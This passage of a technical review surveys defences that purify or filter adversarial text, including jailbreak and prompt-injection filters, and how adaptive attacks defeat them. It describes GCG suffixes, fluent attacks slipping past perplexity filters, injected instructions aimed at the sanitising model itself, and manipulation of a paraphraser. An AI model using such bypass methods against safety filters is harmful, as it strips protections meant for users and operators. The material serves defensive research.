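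Mozes and colleagues' method replaces each word whose frequency in the classifier's training data falls below a threshold with the most common of its near-synonyms, which come from WordNet and word embeddings. It then classifies the text before and after these replacements, and flags the text as attacked if the classifier's confidence in its original prediction drops by more than a threshold γ. They set γ so that the method flags at most 10% of the clean texts in a validation set.

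In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the classifier switched to negative. The frequency rule restored both "smart" and "sweet". DISP changed "a impertinent" to "the little" and left "odoriferous" in place, but this was still enough to return the classifier to positive.

Mozes and colleagues compared the two methods on a RoBERTa classifier:

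| Data | Attack | No defence | DISP | Frequency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| IMDb | Genetic algorithm | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% |
| SST-2 | Genetic algorithm | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% |

Rewriting clean texts by this rule lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. Blocking every text that triggers the alarm would do far more harm, because on IMDb the alarm flagged 9.3% of clean reviews as well as 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks. If one incoming review in 100 were such an attack, only about one flagged review in 13 would be an attack.

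Replacing rare words fails if the attacker uses common ones. When Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words, the attacks became considerably weaker because fewer candidates remained. But BERT-Attack already succeeds without relying much on rare words. The defense can also replace rare words that carry the meaning. For example, "phishing" may well be rarer in news articles than many of an attacker's substitutes.

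Yang and Li got much weaker results from the same rule. In their test on SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 23.4% to 39.2%. They used a different classifier and a newer implementation of the attack, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the rule's success against PWWS evidently varies with the test setup.

### Repair by counter-attack

Yang and Li's defence, RAPID, detects attacked texts without locating the altered words. When it flags a text, it runs an attack program on it to push the classifier away from its current answer, on the assumption that this answer is wrong. In their example, an attacker changed "exploration" to "investigation". The repair leaves "investigation" in place and introduces the word "interesting", and the classifier then gives the right answer again.

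The detector and the classifier are parts of one model, which Yang and Li train on clean texts and on the output of three attacks: BAE, PWWS and TextFooler. For each flagged text, PWWS produces three repaired versions, and RAPID takes its answer from the one whose hidden states most resemble those of the other two. Yang and Li report these figures for BERT on SST-2, where clean accuracy is 91.7%:

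| Attack | Used to train the detector | Attacked texts detected | No defence | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Yes | 94.0% | 23.4% | 89.9% |
| TextFooler | Yes | 94.0% | 16.2% | 89.7% |
| PSO (word swaps) | No | 87.5% | 8.0% | 82.6% |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | No | 95.4% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| CLARE (changes that fit the context) | No | 62.5% | 2.6% | 65.3% |

RAPID handled some attacks it had not seen in training, but it missed more than a third of CLARE's texts. Yang and Li suggest adding CLARE's output to the training data, which would again require the defender to know the attack in advance.

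On tasks with two categories, repair figures are weak evidence that a method restores the text's meaning, because any change to a wrong answer makes it right. RAPID repaired 99.99% of the detected attacks on Amazon reviews, which have two categories, under all three training attacks. It repaired about 96% of those on news items, which have four categories. The news result is better evidence that the method tends to recover the correct category, because a counter-attack there can end in another wrong one.

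For the same reason, a false alarm does more harm with RAPID than with the other methods. If RAPID flags a clean text that the classifier has labelled correctly, the counter-attack pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. Yang and Li put the false-alarm rate at about 2%. They also warn that the counter-attack's changes may alter the text's meaning, which could make the method unsafe for tasks such as translation.

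Some of RAPID's gain may not come from repair. Under the PSO attack on AG News, the undefended classifier got 14.8% right and RAPID detected 68.5% of attacked texts. Even if RAPID had repaired every text it detected, accuracy should have reached only about 73%, but Yang and Li report 90.4%. RAPID's joint training includes adversarial training, which may account for the difference.

### Improbable strings in prompts

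The near-gibberish strings in many jailbreaks are another target for detection. GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, uses the model's gradients to search for a string to append to the request. A filter can look for such strings by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a filter that rejects a prompt if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. A second version applies the threshold to windows of ten tokens, so that a long ordinary request cannot hide a short improbable string. Ordinary GCG has trouble finding strings that are both effective and probable. When the attack also optimised for low perplexity, it almost always got past the plain filter, but less reliably past the windowed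 one.

These filters reject the whole prompt, whereas *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) presents a defence that can strip the suspicious string and pass on the rest. Repair is easier here than after a word swap because the attacker has only added text. Deleting the addition restores the original request, without needing a model to predict the original word.

Using perplexity to find added text works only if that text is improbable. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of fluent attacks. The filter flagged none of the records at any of five thresholds, including the 346 in which the attack succeeded. Ordinary prompts can also look improbable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential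 Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documents and multilingual text.

Some newer defences detect text by what it does rather than how improbable it is. They target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a language model reads for a user. *PISanitizer* (2025) defines the task as removing the injected tokens before the model reads the text, while keeping the text useful. The detector in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) classifies each token separately and deletes those it flags. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) works on whole sentences, starting with a suspicious one and removing it along with any suspicious neighbours.

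Such filters may still depend on a description of the attack. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) trains its filter on clean data with simulated injections added, 20% of them at the start, 20% at the end and 60% at a random position. These proportions act much like a noise model, except that they describe what the defender expects an attacker to do. Similarly, *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) uses examples of five known kinds of alteration to derive instructions for correcting altered questions.

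Choosing the right word is also a problem when repairing misspelled prompts. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which a small language model flagged improbable tokens and a corrector replaced each flagged word with the most frequent vocabulary word within two edits. The corrector restored 67% of the corrupted words. The test covered four open-weight language models on school maths problems and yes/no questions. The repairs did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and they significantly reduced it in one. Each combination had only 100 items, so the test could have missed small gains.

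## Rewriting the whole text with a large language model

Blank-fillers and detectors both rely on an assumption about how attackers alter text. Moraffah and colleagues argue that a large language model makes such assumptions unnecessary because it understands context well enough to work out what a damaged sentence was supposed to say. A defender can ask the model for a clean version without describing the perturbation, which the researchers consider the ideal way to purify text.

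The method sends each attacked text to GPT-3.5 with a single prompt. The prompt asks the model to act as a teacher grading a quiz, in which the text is the question and its category is a student's answer. It says that an attack has altered the text and led to a wrong answer, and it includes the altered text, the wrong category, the correct category and a list of all the categories. GPT-3.5 has to write a sentence that means the same as the altered one but that the classifier will put in the correct category.

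When TextFooler had 50 candidates per word, BERT correctly classified 73.5% of the rewritten film reviews and 81.3% of the rewritten news items. Li, Song and Qiu had reported 51.0% and 34.9% for their blank-filling purifier. Rewriting was also much less sensitive than blank-filling to the number of candidates. With 12 per word, BERT's accuracy after rewriting was 79.3% on reviews and 83.6% on news.

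### What the prompt gives away

These results are weak evidence of how well the method would protect a classifier in use, because the prompt contains the correct category. A defender who already knew the category wouldn't need a classifier. GPT-3.5 could also reveal the category to the classifier, for example by making a text sound more like science news, without identifying what the attacker had changed.

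Moraffah and colleagues tried two shorter prompts on the news items, again with 50 candidates per word:

| Prompt | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 81.3% |
| Without the instruction to correct the category | 78% |
| Plain request for a paraphrase | 52.7% |

They take the 78% to mean that the method works nearly as well when the correct category is unknown. That follows only if the second prompt also left out the category itself. Even a prompt that named only the wrong category would reveal the correct one, because film reviews have just two categories.

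The paraphrase prompt contains no category, so its result of 52.7% is the safest estimate of what GPT-3.5 could do unaided. This is well above an undefended classifier's 19.4%, but about the same as the 53.5% MaskPure reached with averaged scores.

MaskPure's test was also harder. Moraffah and colleagues ran TextFooler against the classifier alone and rewrote the resulting texts afterwards, so TextFooler never had to overcome GPT-3.5's rewriting. Li, Song and Qiu let TextFooler attack their whole system, and Moraffah and colleagues copied the resulting figures into their own table. The comparison therefore favours GPT-3.5. The table also gives 95.1% for BERT on clean news, but this appears to be the classifier's accuracy without the purifier, so it doesn't show how rewriting affects unattacked texts.

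The classifier can choose the correct category even when GPT-3.5 hasn't repaired the text. In the Wiltshire item, GPT-3.5 kept the attacker's "deception battalion massa" and condensed the rest into a warning about a "phishing email scam". The classifier correctly labeled the result as science, with 99.4% confidence. Putting the words "phishing", "email" and "scam" together may have helped more than any repair.

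Another item reported that consumer prices fell as a sharp rise in energy costs "reversed". TextFooler changed "reversed" to "quashed", among other changes, and GPT-3.5 then wrote that prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs". The classifier correctly labelled the rewritten text as business news with 99.9% confidence, but its claim about energy costs is the opposite of the original's.

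### Learning to undo an attack

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a rewriter called ATINTER that never receives the category. It is based on T5, a language model that takes one text as input and produces another. TextFooler alters a text x in steps, x → x̂₁ → … → x̂ₖ, and each step makes the classifier less confident of the correct category. Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts and taught the rewriter T to undo the attack from any stage, while leaving clean text alone:

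T(x̂ᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k, and T(x) = x.

They then attacked the rewriter and a BERT classifier together, with no limit on queries. In the table below, accuracy under attack is the share of attacks that failed.

| Data | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% | 13.4% → 22.9% | 18.6% → 25.3% | 33.9% → 34.2% |
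| MNLI | 83.5% → 83.0% | 1.1% → 16.1% | 2.4% → 10.9% | 4.2% → 9.5% | 19.3% → 20.4% |
| AG News | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% | 43.2% → 63.9% | 38.9% → 49.7% | 84.8% → 87.3% |

Rewriting barely reduced accuracy on clean texts, probably because the model was also trained to copy clean texts unchanged. It helped most against TextFooler, the attack used in its training, and hardly at all against BAE. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it did little against BAE because BAE takes its replacement words from BERT. Rewriting also helped somewhat against DeepWordBug's misspellings, which the model had not seen in training.

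ATINTER therefore has something close to a noise model, learned from TextFooler's output. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues first trained the rewriter to undo random noise. They took 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, replaced 15% of the words with words that had nearby embeddings, and had the rewriter restore the originals. This added more than 2.5 points to accuracy under attack.

Larger rewriters did better, which supports the idea that more capable models are better at restoring text. On SST-2, average accuracy under the five attacks Gupta and colleagues used rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%.

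A defender can also use the rewriter, without retraining it, to protect another classifier. The version trained to protect BERT on SST-2 raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%. It helped less on a different kind of text, raising BERT's accuracy on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for a rewriter trained on news.

### Rewording everything

In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce three versions of each text: a paraphrase, a summary, and a translation into another language and back. They gave GPT-4o no information about the attack or the categories. The classifier labels all three versions, and the majority label becomes the final prediction. Jiang and colleagues reason that an attack depends on details of wording that hardly matter to a reader, so rewriting the text with the same meaning should remove them.

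Their tests also included ATINTER and a cheaper version of their own method, which used three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o:

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 4.7% | 94.6% | 17.3% |
| ATINTER | 91.0% | 24.2% | 93.9% | 74.4% |
| Three GPT-4o versions | 92.1% | 79.1% | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Three GPT-2 versions | 88.8% | 74.0% | 88.8% | 82.0% |

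The classifier was BERT for SST-2 and RoBERTa for AG News. Jiang and colleagues say that rewording improved accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences, but their percentages fit a sample of 277 texts, which would mean that only one more sentence was classified correctly. On AG News, six fewer items were classified correctly.

The 86.3% is better evidence for Moraffah and colleagues' idea than their own 81.3%, because GPT-4o had no help from the correct category. The 86.3% is also much higher than the 52.7% for GPT-3.5's paraphrases. The difference could come from the stronger model, the vote among three versions, or the choice of classifier.

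Jiang and colleagues also reworded attacks made beforehand, so their results don't show what would happen if the attacker took the rewording into account. ATINTER's 24.2% on SST-2 in their comparison almost equals the 24.0% that Gupta and colleagues measured when the attacker targeted the whole system. This is puzzling, because one would expect attacks made beforehand to be easier to stop.

Unlike random noise on tokens, paraphrasing can change most of the words in a text, including the attacker's, while keeping most of the meaning. In this respect it resembles Gaussian noise on images. But the changes aren't independent of the attack, because the model's output depends on the attacker's words. For example, if the model treats "deception battalion" as the name of a police unit, it will keep the phrase.

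### Telling the model what to look for

Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024) used a more detailed prompt to protect language models that work as classifiers in *Large Language Model Sentinel*. They describe the classification task in the prompt and warn that some inputs may contain an attack. They tell the rewriter to leave ordinary text unchanged and to modify attacked text so that it gets the correct label, without saying what that label is. The prompt also includes advice, such as changing as few characters as possible and correcting clear spelling errors.

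They tested it against PromptAttack, in which a language model alters letters, words or whole sentences. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the attack's average success rate over six tasks fell from 42.3% to 13.2%. For a stronger version whose prompt includes examples, the rate fell from 48.8% to 19.4%.

A rewriter that is given the task can work out the answer and make it more obvious in the text. Some of Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this may have happened. On one version of MNLI, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 66.4% on the clean examples, but 74.2% after an attack added stray characters and the rewriter cleaned the text. If the rewriter had only restored the original text, accuracy should not have risen above the clean level. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 128 examples, so part of the difference may be chance.

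The same kind of attack adds at most two characters to the end of a sentence, which a reader would spot immediately. But accuracy on SST-2 after rewriting was only 66.4% against the stronger version of the attack, compared with 97.7% on clean sentences. Lin and colleagues then added a second prompt that describes the harmful content to look for. This helps, but it again requires a description of the perturbation.

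*ExplainableGuard* uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, to check the letters, words, sentence structure and meaning of each text in turn. This lowered PromptAttack's success rate on SST-2 from 56.0% to 40.9%, while the simpler prompt of Lin and colleagues lowered it to 23.8%. On IMDb, where the texts are much longer, ExplainableGuard lowered the success rate from 38.7% to 30.1%.

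The model's explanations are another benefit, but they can be wrong about the attack. When it corrected "gurl", it explained that the misspelling was probably meant to get past child-safety filters. The text actually came from a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### Translating there and back

Translation can reword text without a large language model. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) ran six attacks on film reviews and translated the altered texts into Spanish, German or French and back into English. On average, more than 66% of the altered texts no longer fooled the classifier after being translated through at least one of the three languages.

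A defender who picks a single language would do less well, because the language that works may differ from text to text. About half of TextFooler's altered texts still fooled the classifier after being translated into any given language and back, even though TextFooler was the attack that translation disrupted most.

Bhandari and Chen then changed the attacks to take translation into account. Their version tries a word swap, translates the result into another language and back, and discards the swap if the classifier then labels the text correctly, so the altered texts it keeps all survive translation through the chosen languages. Such texts are harder to find, but the modified attacks still succeeded on 60–75% as many texts as the original attacks. Preparing for two languages also helped against the third, with 67–74% of these texts surviving a round trip through it.

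Translation can also lower accuracy on clean text. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested translating inputs into French and back as a defence against phrases that an attacker plants in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 95.3% to 85.8% on SST-2, and from 84.3% to 79.2% on MNLI. The loss on SST-2 is much larger than any that Jiang and colleagues found with GPT-4o, so better language models have probably made rewording less damaging.

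### Rewording prompts and splitting their tokens

Rewording, like DiffTextPure, works particularly well against the near-gibberish strings that GCG adds to harmful requests. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested this by having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before an open chatbot read it. The figures are the shares of harmful requests that the chatbot fulfilled:

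| Chatbot | With GCG string | With GCG string, paraphrased | Without GCG string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the adversarial string's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It made little difference for Alpaca, which fulfils nearly all harmful requests even without the string. Alpaca's small drop in fulfilled requests occurred because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase.

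The paraphrases kept the harmful meaning, which a safety-trained chatbot needs in order to refuse a request. One request to hack into a secure network became a request to "breach a highly protected network", and the chatbot refused it. DiffTextPure, by contrast, sometimes turned such a request into a harmless one.

Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered the quality of the answers by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information.

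The same paper tested a milder change that leaves every letter in place. A tokenizer builds tokens by merging short pieces into longer ones. If it skips some merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". The idea is that GCG's string depends on an exact sequence of tokens, while the chatbot can still read ordinary words in pieces.

With 40% of the merges skipped, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on a third chatbot, Falcon. Splitting tokens also made Vicuna fulfil slightly more harmful requests that had no added string (11% instead of 6%), presumably because its safety training used normal tokens. On ordinary instructions, Vicuna's win rate against comparison answers fell from 54.4% to 47.6%.

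Random token splitting is the only noise on tokens that changes the model's input without changing the text a reader sees. But it also leaves the attacker's words in place. If an attacker has replaced "police" with "gendarmerie", the classifier still receives "gendarmerie", just split into different tokens.

### Changes of meaning and extra cost

A model that rewrites text has to distinguish an attacker's changes from odd statements the author wrote. In one of ExplainableGuard's examples, a reviewer praises a film, complains about the ending, and concludes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." The model replaced "hate" with "love" because the sentence contradicted the rest of the review. The change was very likely right, since "except for that" makes little sense otherwise. In another example, the model deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a favourable sentence.

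The same reasoning would also lead the model to change a genuine review by someone who admired many things about a film and still hated it. Purifiers that refill random blanks make such mistakes by accident, but a capable rewriter makes them systematically because it tends to produce consistent text. The result reads well, so nobody who sees only the rewritten version would suspect a change. Accuracy figures reveal these errors only when the category changes.

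Rewriting also takes time. ATINTER and its classifier took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier's last layer. That is still fairly fast for a defence that does not change the classifier, and SAFER, which classifies many copies of the text with random synonyms, was slower. *ExplainableGuard* describes its processing time as prohibitive for real-time use with many texts.

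Jiang and colleagues' method needs three rewrites from GPT-4o and three classifications for every text. They trained the GPT-2 versions partly to reduce this cost and partly for defenders who can't send private text to an outside company. Clean accuracy is lower with the GPT-2 versions, by 2.9 points on SST-2 and 5.8 on AG News.

### When the attacker writes to the rewriter

An attacker can also try to manipulate the rewriter, since it reads the attacker's text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* shows that this is possible when the attacker has full access to the paraphrasing model. The paper uses GCG to find a string that makes Llama-2-7B, when asked for a paraphrase, return a chosen sequence of ten adversarial tokens exactly. An attacker could thus submit a string that the defence itself turns into a harmful one. The paper predicts that this would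 be much harder if the attacker didn't know the paraphrasing model or its prompt.

Gupta and colleagues likewise acknowledge that someone could attack ATINTER itself. They did not test this, but they think it would be difficult because the attacker sees only the classifier's scores and because small changes to the input tend to cause larger changes in the rewritten text. When Lin and colleagues set an attacking language model against their rewriter, neither won outright.

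The risk is greatest with prompt injection, because the attacker's text already consists of instructions. Several recent defences nevertheless use a language model to remove them. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf model to detect injected instructions in a piece of data and extract them for removal. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar filter for the results an AI agent gets from its tools. The filter receives each result along with the user's original task, and removes any instructions unrelated to that task. It has an advantage over a purifier for news items or reviews, because it can compare the suspicious text with a trusted one.

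An attacker can address an injected instruction to the filter itself. *PISanitizer* tests its own defence against text that tells the model to do nothing if its task is to sanitise. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* argues that a filter based on a language model has the same weaknesses as the model it protects. For example, it reports that DataSentinel, a detector of this kind, failed every time against an adaptive attack.

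Fixed-rule filters can't follow an attacker's instructions, but they have trouble telling harmful text from useful text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) studies attacks that imitate the punctuation separating one piece of an agent's data from the next. Many characters can imitate this punctuation, so a filter has to strip a broad range of them, including characters that belong in web addresses and file paths. In tests on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, stripping these characters made the attacks less successful but also the models much less useful.

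## Testing purifiers against attackers who know the defence

A purifier's score depends heavily on what the tester lets the attacker know. Moraffah and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both had a language model rewrite texts that the attack had already altered. In this kind of test, called a static evaluation, the tester makes adversarial examples against the undefended model and then runs them through the defence. A high score shows that the purifier can undo an attack designed without regard to it. This is weak evidence of broader robustness, because almost any alteration can spoil a finely tuned attack. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) rounded the colour values of attacked images to the usual whole numbers from 0 to 255. With no other defence, the classifier then got 38.25% of the images right, because the attack had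 relied on fractional values. An attacker who expected the rounding could use only whole-number changes.

In a black-box test, the attack program sends inputs to the complete defended system and sees only the answers. Li and colleagues tested their blank-filling purifier this way, as did Gupta and colleagues with their rewriter. A high score means a particular program failed to get past the purifier. But the attack programs TextFooler and BERT-Attack were designed for ordinary classifiers, which always give the same answer to the same text, and neither program adjusts its search when the answers vary.

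In a white-box adaptive attack, the attacker knows every part of the system and designs the attack around it. Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy under even this attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, since the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. An attacker who knows less should do no better, so the same score is also a cautious estimate of accuracy under everyday conditions. Only a proof, such as a certified radius, can give a lower limit on worst-case accuracy.

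### What happened to DiffPure's 70.6%

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with a white-box attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Such an attack needs the gradient, which measures how a small change in each colour value affects the classifier's error. For DiffPure, the attacker has to trace that effect through about 100 denoising steps, and each step takes more memory. They therefore used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. They also averaged over 20 random draws of the noise.

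*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found that these gradient estimates made the attack too weak. The paper instead calculated gradients directly through a shortened process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps. It then used projected gradient descent (PGD), a simple attack that repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that increases error. Against PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the old gradients and 46.8% with the new ones. AutoAttack, which Nie and colleagues had used, was weaker than PGD, leaving accuracy at 63.6% even with the new gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failures on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness.

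Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested DiffPure against attacks of different strengths. With 20 steps and one random draw per step, DiffPure appeared almost as robust as in the original paper. More steps and draws brought its robustness close to the lower figure, and *ADBM* (2024) reported nearly the same result with its own attack.

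| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, up to 8 steps per colour value) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (2022) | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, direct gradients (2023) | 63.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 1 draw per step (2024) | 69.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws per step (2024) | 56.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step (2024) | 48.9% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 20 draws per step (2023) | 46.8% |
| PGD, full gradients, many steps and draws (2024) | 45.8% |

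Other purifiers lost even more accuracy in the 2023 tests. The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues fell from 66.9% to 33.5%. DISCO, which predicts clean colours without a diffusion model, fell from 47.2% to zero. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that keeps its output close to the input image, fell from 75.6% to 24.1%.

The higher figures for these purifiers came from BPDA, a shortcut that replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. BPDA also produced the 81.4% that made DiffPure look so much better than the 2019 masking purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that BPDA fails here because it treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. That is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers considerably alter even clean pictures.

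A weak test can also mislead purifier designers. Under BPDA, GDMP scored about 75% whether or not it was constrained to keep its output similar to the input. Under direct gradients, it scored 38.4% without the constraint and 6.9% with the version of the constraint that gave the highest accuracy on clean images. A designer who relied on BPDA would probably have chosen that version for its clean accuracy.

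### Randomness and repeated tries

Liu and colleagues also tested purifiers against attackers who know the exact random numbers the purifier will draw. They compared two DiffPure-style purifiers. One draws random noise only at the start, and lost almost all its accuracy once the attacker knew that noise. The other also draws fresh noise during denoising, and kept much of its accuracy until the attacker knew both sets of numbers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports 16.8% accuracy for diffusion purification when the attacker knows all the random numbers.

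Accuracy is unlikely to fall as low as 16.8% in practice, because a real attacker could rarely predict the random numbers. But the experiment separates two effects that ordinary tests measure together. The purifiers remove some of the perturbation, and their randomness keeps the attacker from finding the most damaging one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second effect accounts for most of the accuracy.

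Randomness also gives the attacker extra chances. If a purifier leads to the right answer in 90% of its runs on an attacked picture, an attacker who submits the picture ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) warns that running each picture only once underestimates this risk. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) argues that gradient attacks in effect target the diffusion model, so that the purifier produces adversarial pictures. According to the same paper, diffusion purification collapses once the test allows for randomness and repeated submissions.

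Repeated tries matter more in some uses than in others. A spammer can resend a message until it gets past a filter, but some attackers get only one attempt.

### The best current figures for images

Newer purifiers have recovered part of the loss. The best result Liu and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 66.4%, or 69.6% with a larger classifier. They used a newer diffusion model and trained it further on adversarial perturbations, which makes the purifier less independent of particular attacks. They also measured these results with the lighter attack, which uses 20 steps and ten draws. The heavier attack lowered the scores of the other purifiers they tested by another 5 to 7 points.

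Purifiers that aren't trained on perturbations score lower. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* proposes one that cleans each picture eight times with increasing noise. This purifier reached 55.8%, compared with 66.0% for a classifier with adversarial training. NADD, the purifier with very heavy noise, reached 59.5% in its authors' tests. Purification compares better on ImageNet, where the eight-pass method scored 42.2% and the best adversarially trained classifier in the same comparison scored 39.1%. Nguyen and colleagues claim a record 44.2% for NADD.

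Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report that purifiers withstand adaptive attacks better if they adjust the image directly and use a diffusion model to score each adjustment. They also warn that testing such purifiers with attacks that use wrongly calculated gradients severely overstates their accuracy. In 2022, the same mistake made DiffPure look better than it was.

The relevant CIFAR-10 standard for text purifiers is therefore closer to 45–60% than to 70.6%. Even that range is demanding in one respect, because CIFAR-10 images are sorted into ten categories and film reviews into only two.

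### Why the same test is harder on text

Attacks on image purifiers improved largely because testers calculated better gradients. A text purifier interrupts this calculation when it chooses a word. If BERT is filling a blank, a tiny change to its input either leaves the chosen word the same or switches it to another, so there is no gradual change from which to calculate a gradient. The attacker can approximate the gradient, or try different replacements and check the results.

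Chen and colleagues attacked Llama-3-8B behind a filter that rejects improbable prompts, using 50 harmful requests and running each test three times. The attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests when it chose replacement tokens by trial and error, but on only 42.7% when it used gradients. The three runs with gradients succeeded on 4%, 42% and 82% of requests, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated the filter's protection.

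Other details of the test mattered even more. When the attack ignored the filter and targeted only the chatbot, its success rate fell from 88.0% to 8.0%. The rate fell to 9.3% when the chatbot split the text into different tokens from those the tester had used to prepare the attack, a mismatch that an extra space can cause. Giving the attack five times as many search steps raised its success rate to 99.3%. Depending on the test, the same filter appeared to stop anywhere from under 1% to 92% of attacks.

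Under the full attack, four defences that add no random noise had refusal rates of 0–2% on three chatbots. DiffTextPure and SmoothLLM, which add random noise, had refusal rates of 62–88%. Chen and colleagues call these figures loose upper limits because the randomness may have hindered the attack's search.

One argument for doubting high robustness figures is that 20 added tokens, such as an instruction to refuse, can make a request harmless, so a safety detector that still flagged over 60% of such attacks would be suspiciously robust. This is a good argument about detectors, but it applies less clearly to the chatbot figures, since a chatbot that obeys an instruction to refuse has done no harm. The proven guarantees also fall well short of the 20 tokens the attack could use. With replacement noise, a Llama-3-8B detector has an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens against changes to the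 end of a prompt.

Random noise slows a word-by-word search. Suppose the classifier's score varies between refilled copies of a text with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the defence averages ten copies per query, and two candidate words differ by one point in their true effect. After one query for each word, the less damaging word appears more effective about 41% of the time, so the attacker is close to guessing. Reducing this error to 5% requires averaging about 540 copies per candidate, which takes 54 queries instead of one. TextFooler needed 357 queries per news item against an undefended classifier, so it would need about 19,000 if each query had to be repeated 54 times.

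An attacker who pays for each query, or who might attract attention, may well give up. But a tester with a copy of the system can run the 19,000 queries, and a test that queries only once per candidate is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do. The number of queries needed also depends heavily on how much the scores vary. If they varied half as much, 14 queries per candidate would be enough.

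A tester could also fix the random choices, as Liu and colleagues did for images, so that the purifier blanks the same positions every time. The closest result for text is that PURE withstood TextFooler less well when its designers removed the randomness.

Researchers have also attacked image purifiers more than text purifiers. Alotaibi and Ahmed list eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers and only four that use them to attack text or language models. They expect some image techniques to carry over to text, including one that calculates gradients through a purifier piece by piece. If they are right, accuracy figures for text purifiers may fall as DiffPure's did.

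### Settings that change the score

Even in black-box tests, the tester's choice of attack settings can affect the result as much as the purifier does. Raising the number of TextFooler's candidates per word from 12 to 50 lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' purifier on film reviews by about 30 points. Limits on how similar the altered text must be to the original have an even larger effect. Under the stricter limits of Morris and colleagues, TextFooler rarely succeeds even against undefended BERT, so a purifier tested under them would have little to repair.

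Small samples add uncertainty. Li and colleagues compared versions of their purifier on 100 reviews. At that size, a measured accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the four points they gained from joint training could easily be chance. A refusal rate of 86% on 50 requests has a margin of about 10 points. DiffPure's accuracy of 46.8% on 512 pictures has a margin of about 4 points, so the fall from 70.6% is far too large to be chance.

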